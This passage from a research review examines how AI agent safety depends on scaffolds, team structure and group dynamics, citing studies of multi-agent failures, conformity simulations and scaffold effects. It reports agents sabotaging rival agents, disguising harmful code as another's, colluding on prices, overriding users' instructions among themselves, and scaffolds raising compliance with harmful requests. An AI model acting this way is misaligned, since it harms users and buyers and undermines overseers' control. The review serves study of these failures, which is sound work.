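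Some reports of large effects rest on little data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on customer-service tasks. With 15 tasks per combination, that is a difference of four tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a much larger test, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the scaffold hardly affected success. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold mattered more for cost, since one model, Kimi K3, used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The small shares partly reflect the choice of models and scaffolds. The three scaffolds were similar, so the test didn't measure how a poor one would affect success. Still, the result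 is good evidence that the choice among capable scaffolds can have little effect on success.

### Finding the component that caused a failure

When an agent or a team of agents fails, developers want to reason from the whole back to the faulty part. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. They looked for the decisive error in each run, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

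The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It identified the responsible agent best when given the whole record at once, and the step best when it went through the record one step at a time.

| | Best method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 53.5% | about 21% |
| Decisive step | 14.2% | about 12% |

Reasoning models available at the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across failures. Across all the failures of one team, each method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first without knowing what went wrong in any particular run.

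Even a perfect method for tracing an agent's failure to one module would need a convention for choosing between mistakes. Suppose a retriever returns an outdated price and the checker doesn't catch it. Correcting either mistake would give the right answer. If the convention is to attribute the failure to the first mistake, the retriever is at fault, but the developer may find it easier to fix the checker.

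Wang and colleagues reread 88 of the same failures and placed the start of the error before the labelled step in 37 of them. Those labels may still be right, since an early error can be recoverable and a later one decisive. A more serious problem is that the labels name only agents. In 26 of the 58 failures from one carefully built team, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels blame an agent other than the coordinating one for most of these 26 failures. An earlier mistake may already have doomed some of these runs, but anyone who examined only the agents would have missed the filter, which ended nearly half of the team's failed runs.

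### The same model in conversation and with tools

Safety tests of a model usually consist of conversations, so several studies have measured whether the results carry over to agents. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model refused 58% of harmful requests in an ordinary chat format. When the researchers added a description of an agent's role, a list of tools and instructions for using them, it refused 3% of the same requests.

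A scaffold can raise or lower a model's compliance with harmful requests, and the size of the change depends on the scaffold. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without scaffolds for scientific work. On plainly worded harmful requests, a scaffold called DrugAgent raised a model's compliance rate from 2% to 72%, while some other scaffolds left compliance about the same or lowered it. Developers therefore can't estimate an agent's safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's safety score in chat.

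Such gaps may arise partly because a chat request usually states the harm, while an agent often has to work it out from what it encounters. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the general-purpose models took the harmful action in 1% to 22% of cases. When the agents had to recognise the hazard from the screens, the rate was 16 to 81 percentage points higher in all ten configurations. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. For example, the rate for Qwen3.8-Max fell from 92% to 47%.

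Scaffolds also change how much harm an agent can do. Suppose a model agrees to half of all harmful requests and can complete 40% of those it accepts, so it carries out 20% of all the requests. If better tools raise the completion rate to 80%, it carries out 40% of all the requests, although it is no more willing than before. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that, with identical instructions, models completed more harmful tasks through a text terminal than through a graphical interface, where they often got lost. A low rate of harm may therefore mean that an agent lacks skill, and a better interface could raise the rate. Researchers can distinguish lack of skill from refusal by giving the agent harmless versions of the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks but 82.7% of the harmless versions, so refusals accounted for much of the difference.

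### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that testing a model alone cannot answer most questions about misuse. Their example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and only the linked page is malicious. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context later, in which case the harm again comes from something outside the model.

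Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still recommend testing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used.

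*The AI Safety Paradox*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that a model's refusals can make a system less safe, because developers who see them may skip other controls. It compares the model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still processes one step of a fraud. Banks use transaction limits and audits to catch such frauds. The post gives no data on how often developers skip controls for this reason.

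In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. Most of the original essay is compatible with this view because it allows exceptions. The chat and agent comparisons support both sides. The same model can be much less safe in a different scaffold, but the models in *SEAM* usually avoided harm once the user had described the hazard, which is a useful property in a model.

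Tests of a model show the limits of any system built on it only if the testers gave the model tools and instructions as good as any that later users will have. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in testing might do so as part of an agent with better tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks on a programming benchmark, depending on the scaffold. Testing it only in the weakest scaffold would have underestimated it by 20 percentage points. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, so the choice of scaffold may matter less for stronger models, though high scores also leave less room for improvement.

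Users can also add what the model lacks, such as a specialised program or a second model, and they may do so long after the test. A failed attempt at a dangerous task is therefore weak evidence that future systems using the model will fail too, unless the model fell far short with the best tools available. A successful attempt is much stronger evidence, because any system that uses the model could have the same ability unless something in the system blocks it.

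## Experiments comparing one model alone with a team of the same model

When every member of a team runs on the same model, any difference between the team and the model alone must come from something other than the model, such as how the team divides its work. Shen and colleagues used this comparison to test whether a team follows its developer's rules as well as a single copy of the model does.

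### Ten consultancy jobs and two programs

Ten of the twelve tasks are set in an AI consultancy. A client asks for a proposal, and agents acting as managers, specialists and interns discuss the request by email over several rounds. One of them, the communications director, then writes the proposal. The researchers modelled each request on a case in which US authorities had penalised a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent because they refinance often and pay late fees, and that these customers often come from poorer households and certain minority communities. The request is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

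In the other two tasks, a software team writes a program. One program recommends 50 news articles. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so a program that only maximises views will recommend false ones. The other program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

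Each result gets a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. Seven language models from several companies grade proposals on both, using ethics questions drawn from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. To score programs, the researchers run the code on new data and count the views and false articles, or the costs and missed cases.

The single agent received the same task as the team. In the consultancy, it also received the list of roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone could not explain a difference between the agent and the team. In the software tasks, it got extra turns.

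Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single agent. In one run of the lending task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed transparent loans and financial education. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, selling loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend these practices to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

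Refusals explain about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals score very high on ethics. Leaving out the refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale of 1 to 7.

The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore gave 74 proposals to paid volunteers without revealing which system wrote them, and asked what would happen if the client carried them out. The volunteers' ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the language models for the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so the level of agreement between raters is unknown.

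In the software tasks, "more effective" and "less ethical" are largely the same finding. *Aligning AI Teams*, the follow-up study, uses a version of the sepsis task with 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of the cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharges the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost is $1,445, so no program can meet both targets. A program that saves more money will usually miss more cases. The teams therefore chose a different tradeoff between money and safety than the single model did.

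### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. The first is the division of work. A single agent sees the whole problem, while a team member may see only a request for revenue projections or a web search. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles mostly did their part without considering ethics. The team tended to overlook anything the manager left out of a subtask. For the news program, single agents usually combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, but teams almost never included such safeguards.

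In one software team, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, and a different agent wrote the formula for ranking articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The program put the articles with the highest priority first. At a confidence of 0.9, an article that is probably false, with a misinformation score of 0.9, gets a priority of 0.90, while one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.34. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. The formula would make sense in a tool that lists suspicious articles for a moderator, so the agents may have misunderstood each other rather than decided to spread falsehoods. Shen and colleagues accept that poor coordination can produce unethical results.

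The second cause is that warnings did not spread. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. The communications director heard mostly from agents willing to go ahead.

A team's rule for handling refusals can make the team less cautious than any of its members. Suppose each of ten agents refuses a request with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the team produces a proposal unless all ten refuse, it refuses about six times in a million. If a single refusal stops the work, the team refuses 97% of the time. Copies of one model would not refuse independently, so both effects would be smaller, but the rule would still matter.

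In the software teams, reviewers deferred to their colleagues. One agent had written a balanced ranking algorithm, then approved a colleague's evaluation script that maximised misinformation, without mentioning the conflict. Other reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

The size and structure of the team mattered less. Software teams of two, four and eight copies of Opus 4.1 all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for one agent. Among 90 randomly generated consultancies, hierarchies and hub-and-spoke arrangements did only slightly worse than other structures.

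### Newer models and other companies' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The change in the gap from one column to the next is the interaction between the model and the team. It is large in the first two settings, where the gap nearly closes, and zero in the third, news. There, Opus 4.5 scored 0.213 higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, so the gap between team and single agent stayed the same. A team of Opus 4.5 agents still scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

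Claude Sonnet 4 also had large gaps, but OpenAI's models mostly had none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, so its teams, which also scored low, could not do much worse. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails, and a single agent frequently did better on business. The researchers also graded OpenAI's models against the company's own Model Spec, since Claude's constitution is not OpenAI's standard, and again found gaps in only some scenarios.

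The sepsis gap nearly closed with Opus 4.5, but it was large again with some later models. *Aligning AI Teams* ran five Claude models as teams of one manager and eight coders. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour on one task from its behaviour on the other, or from how new the model was.

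### When nobody checks the finished program

*Aligning AI Teams* proposes that these teams suffer from diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Each coder finishes one module, and nobody takes responsibility for the assembled program's safety.

To measure this, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after adjusting for these behaviours. The table gives the advantage as a share of sepsis cases caught, for all five models combined.

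| Behaviours allowed for | Single agent's advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.241 |
| Testing | 0.184 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 0.168 |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 0.039 |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. This figure may be too high, because the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's final results. The instructions required it to quote evidence for every label, but the information that a program had missed many cases could still have influenced the labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

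Changing how the team worked provides stronger evidence. Group chat and several kinds of peer review, including reviews focused on safety, did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for its overall safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams into the range of single agents, some of which had also received a reminder about safety. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap. The model was the same before and after the changes, so using it in a team did not inevitably produce poor results.

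### Facts that nobody puts together

Teams can also fail at tasks with no ethical conflict. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer and the facts that reveal the right one are split among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose a place for an evacuation. All four know that a city across a bridge has well-supplied hotels, that a town beyond a tunnel has shelter and volunteers, and that a hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also knows one other fact:

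1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A large fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two count against the tunnel. The hill is the right choice, but an agent can't work this out from its own facts.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time. The agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it. However, nobody had told them that their facts differed, and they tended to agree on an answer based on the facts they all shared without asking what else others might know. Larger groups did worse, and a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict its accuracy in a group.

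On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people:

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One member with all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them from others. Someone choosing between the two for a committee based on individual tests could therefore have chosen wrongly. A simple set of rules for sharing information substantially improved the groups' results.

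Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models, in which groups of four discussed two options and voted. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the evidence that the weaker groups shared was leading them to the wrong answer.

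Making agents more willing to believe a lone colleague would help here but would also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. An agent in a real team has to handle both situations, often without knowing which one it faces.

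### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model with similar instructions often act alike even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game where players earn more by cooperating, all the agents betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

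When many agents make the same choice, a minor fault can become a breakdown. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One such program might have done little harm, but together they made the system almost unusable.

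The agents also colluded on prices. In these experiments, three to eight sellers had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Competition normally protects buyers because each seller gains by charging slightly less than the others. A test with only one seller can't show whether that protection will hold.

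These tests probably make agents look more alike than they will be in practice, because they will have different histories and often different models, as Anthropic notes. Agents can also become more alike by following one another, which matters most in the large populations covered in the next section.

### Conflicts, truces and shared work

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each soon found its work kept disappearing and assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. With every model tested, agents sabotaged their rivals. They shut down the others' programs, disabled their accounts and disguised harmful code as another agent's.

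In 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, the conflict ended with all three agents agreeing to a truce, sometimes after one had locked the others out and then let them back in. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent won by force or the conflict did not end within the four hours. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers gave up their assignments. This ended the fight, but the agents had decided among themselves which users' instructions to abandon. In other truces, they asked a person to decide.

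Teams did well at finding security flaws, where one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and checked one another's reports. Anthropic compared them with independent agents that were each assigned a section of code.

| Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Text processed (million tokens) | Flaws per million tokens |
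|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 266 | 27 | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

The comparison favours the team because the independent agents were told to search the core directories, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside them. In the core directories alone, the team found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a developer would find more by using both.

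Work on shared code was harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were poor. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but conflicts between the changes kept all but a few out of the finished code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

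Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". This is a fair warning against relying on better models, but Mythos 5 did far better than its predecessors at both pooling facts and making peace.

### The order in which agents speak

An aggregate, in Wimsatt's sense, stays the same when its parts are rearranged. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* tests this by changing only the order in which four copies of a model assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The copies act as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each sees what the earlier ones wrote about an application, and the last one decides.

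| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

For Llama 70B, the range corresponds to about 1,250 applications. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. In the larger models, later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time. The later agents were probably following the first, because if each had judged independently and still agreed this often, the order would have made little difference.

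Letting the agents vote separately, with another copy as judge, removes the effect of order. But the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. Llama 70B approved 81.7% and still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

The paper argues that misaligned agents can't explain these differences, because the agents were the same in every order. The differences are good evidence that the arrangement matters, but weaker evidence of a safety failure, because the researchers did not establish a correct approval rate, and changing the order also changes who makes the final decision. All of these models are also old by now.

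### Organisation or ability

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven widely used systems. They sorted them into 14 types in three groups:

- System design (44.2%), such as agents that don't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents (32.3%), such as an agent that ignores a colleague's message. "Misalignment" here means working at cross purposes, not having bad aims.
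- Checking (23.5%), such as accepting work that nobody has properly tested.

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. They used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of the failures came from how the teams were organised. In support, they redesigned teams without changing the model and raised success by up to 15.6%. However, their categories don't separate failures caused by combining agents from failures of single agents. For example, they class an agent repeating a finished step as a system design failure, although an agent working alone could do the same.

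### Were the agents aligned before they met?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups. Großmann acknowledges, however, that the studies cited as evidence define alignment differently, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A team's bad result could therefore come from faults its members already had. Großmann also notes that a harmful outcome does not by itself prove misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident.

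Individual tests could have missed the problem in two ways. First, an agent may do something wrong that no earlier test had prompted. This breaks the assumption that parts behave the same in tests as in use, and a better test of one agent, with scripted colleagues, might reveal the fault. Second, every agent may act reasonably, given its knowledge and its job, while their combined actions cause harm. A test that judges each agent separately would then reveal no fault, however realistic it was.

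Much of the behaviour in the programming-language conflict is of the first kind. Disguising harmful code as a colleague's is wrong whatever the colleague is doing, and a tester could look for it with a single agent and a script that keeps undoing its work. Explicit agreement between sellers on prices is also of the first kind. Only matching prices on a public list is closer to the second kind, since a shop may reasonably respond to its competitors' prices. When an ethical constraint is lost between a manager and a coder, that can also be of the second kind, if the coder never had the information that would have made its work look dangerous.

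The sepsis teams seem to have had both problems. A coder that finishes a module without testing the whole program has done its job, and *Aligning AI Teams* notes that agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. A coder that sees the program missing sick patients and explains this away is harder to excuse. Testing and noticing harm account for 0.073 of the 0.241 gap, and trying to fix it accounts for another 0.129. By this rough measure, failure to act on a known harm mattered more than failure to discover it, though some of the agents that did not act may have been staying within their assignments.

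In the teams that Shen and colleagues built, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the gaps between the single model and the team, and appointing a safety lead with a written specification closed several without changing the model. We would expect both results if the failure requires a model that tends to leave problems to others and a team in which nobody has the job of dealing with them. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the fault lies in the agent or in the combination, just as two attention heads can each be necessary for the same result.

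Großmann answers the objection by saying that the experiments still show that safety training does not guarantee good behaviour by a group. This is the conclusion that matters most to a developer, who never has a perfectly aligned agent, only one that has passed certain tests. Großmann also makes the stronger claim that alignment must be established again at each level of organisation. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that good behaviour sometimes carries over from one model to a team, but the researchers knew this only because they tested the teams.

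Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly by recording everything each member of a failed team saw, giving it to a fresh copy of the model, and having judges assess each reply without knowing how the team's work turned out. Shen and colleagues graded only finished proposals and programs, so their results can't show whether any single contribution was unacceptable. If every reply passed and the finished work still failed, the failure would come from the combination of replies.

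## Simulated populations in which individual leanings fail to predict the group

Members of a working team have different jobs and information, which makes it hard to isolate their influence on one another. Researchers can isolate it by simulating identical agents that only choose between options and see one another's choices. Such groups sometimes settle on an option that their members do not favour. Researchers can often predict when this will happen, but only if they measure how agents respond to others as well as what the agents prefer.

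### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". A run repeated three steps:

1. A program picked one agent at random.
2. The program showed it a list of the other 49 agents' current opinions, in random order and under random names.
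3. The agent replied with the opinion it wanted to support and held that opinion until the program picked it again.

The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

A group's final position could depend on where it started. With Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, groups that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents began with biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed there. The starting point didn't matter on the energy question, where Gemma's groups always ended up supporting renewables, or on the gender question when the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

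De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful or wrong. One of their pairs is pizza and pasta, and if a model leans towards pizza, a group of its copies that settles on pasta counts as misaligned.

### The pull of the majority

To explain these results, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion when the rest of the group was divided in different ways. For almost all models and opinions, the answers fitted one rule:

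P(m) = (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1) / 2

P is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The pull of the majority is b, and the agent's own leaning is h, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Physicists use the same rule for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside field.

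Suppose b is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group m is 0, so an agent picks its preferred option with probability (tanh 0.2 + 1)/2, or about 60%. If 10 of the 50 agents hold that option, m is −0.6 and the probability falls to 12%. That is below the option's current 20% share, so the share tends to shrink further.

| Share of the group that holds the preferred option | Probability that the next agent picks it | What happens to the share |
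|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 98.6% | Stays there |
| 50% | 60% | Rises |
| 40% | 40% | Can go either way |
| 20% | 12% | Falls |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | Stays there |

A group that starts well below 40% therefore ends up with only about 3.5% of its agents choosing the option they each lean towards. A group of 50 could eventually leave this state by chance, but the state can last a very long time.

A group can get stuck in this way only if b is greater than 1 and the size of h is below a threshold:

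h<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With b = 2, the threshold is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. If the agents' leaning is stronger than that, the group returns to its preferred option from any starting point.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers had switched off reasoning in Gemini and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. The percentages also depend on the prompt, since rewording it changed b and h enough to move some pairs across the threshold.

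To test the threshold, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model did not favour. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favoured one. The agents have no memory and see only a shuffled list, so the fitted curve already contains nearly everything that determines their next choice. The test therefore mainly confirms that the curve is accurate and that a formula derived for very large populations works for 50 agents.

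### Agents that never change their minds

A temporary minority can permanently change such a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported "biological sex classification", to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had settled on the other opinion. The ordinary agents switched and did not switch back after the stubborn ones left. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

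An extended version of the formula predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group, and its predictions closely matched the simulations on average. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary agents was enough. In the example with b = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula gives about 15 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50 away from its preferred option, but only about 6 to tip it back. In both cases, the group would keep its new choice after the stubborn agents left.

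Ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few stubborn agents that post constantly on a social network could have the effect of a much larger minority.

### Two models with the same leaning

In an evenly split group, an agent's choice depends only on b multiplied by h. Agents from a model with b = 2, h = 0.1 and from one with b = 1, h = 0.2 therefore both pick their preferred option 60% of the time, and questioning them in evenly split groups can't distinguish the models, however often it is repeated. Yet groups of the first model can get stuck with 3.5% of agents holding the preferred option, while groups of the second settle at about 87% from any starting split.

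The two models do differ when few agents hold the preferred option. If only 10 of 50 agents hold it, the first model picks it 12% of the time and the second picks it 31% of the time. Because 31% is higher than the option's current 20% share, that share recovers in groups of the second model.

An agent's response to different majorities therefore predicts the group, although its leaning does not. A researcher can measure this response in a single agent, without running a group, by showing the agent made-up lists. The equation m = tanh[b(m + h)] is then the combination rule. This is one of the clearer cases in which findings about parts support a conclusion about the whole, and it works because the researchers measured the property that the rule requires.

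However, they estimated h from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of other opinions, and did not measure how each model answers when asked alone. Their measurements therefore don't fully support their claim that agents "perfectly aligned when tested alone" can form misaligned groups.

### Unbiased agents, biased conventions

Other experiments start by testing agents alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter.

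The simulated populations did not choose all letters equally often, even when the individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with chance. By an agent's third interaction, the figure was 56.3%.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with empty memories could not have revealed this, because the model treats the two letters differently only after certain histories.

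As in the opinion experiments, committed agents could overturn an established convention. The share required ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, and also depended on which letter the group had adopted. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started with the weaker letter as their convention abandoned it even without committed agents.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". With two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured a model's choice for every one of them, then used the table of choices to simulate groups without running the model again. These simulations closely matched groups of real agents, so here too the responses of a single agent were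 enough to predict the group.

Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed a few and created new ones. Individual Llama 3.1 70B agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Someone who had tested a group of four would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a group of 24. For most word pairs, the outcome became certain once the group was large enough.

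Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they learned from published research. They described the naming game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that agents following a memorised script would not abandon an established convention under pressure from a minority. They add that if every agent kept its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

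The objection matters more for applying the results elsewhere than for predicting these groups. An unbiased first choice failed to predict the convention here, regardless of where the agents' responses came from. But agents may respond differently to one another in ordinary work that doesn't resemble a well-known game.

### Forecasting an attack on a group with memory

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to real work. Twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents decided whether to dismiss a security alert or escalate it to a person. They met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings and earned points for making the same decision as their partner.

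Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor log entry was missing. Agents acting alone dismissed the alert with the incomplete log about 4 percentage points more often than the other. In groups, agents dismissed the alert with the complete log 28 points more often.

The researchers then tried to predict how honest agents would react to attackers that always argued for dismissal. In groups without attackers, they recorded how often agents dismissed the alert when their memory held zero to five dismissals. From this they calculated the dismissal rate the group would settle at if some members always dismissed.

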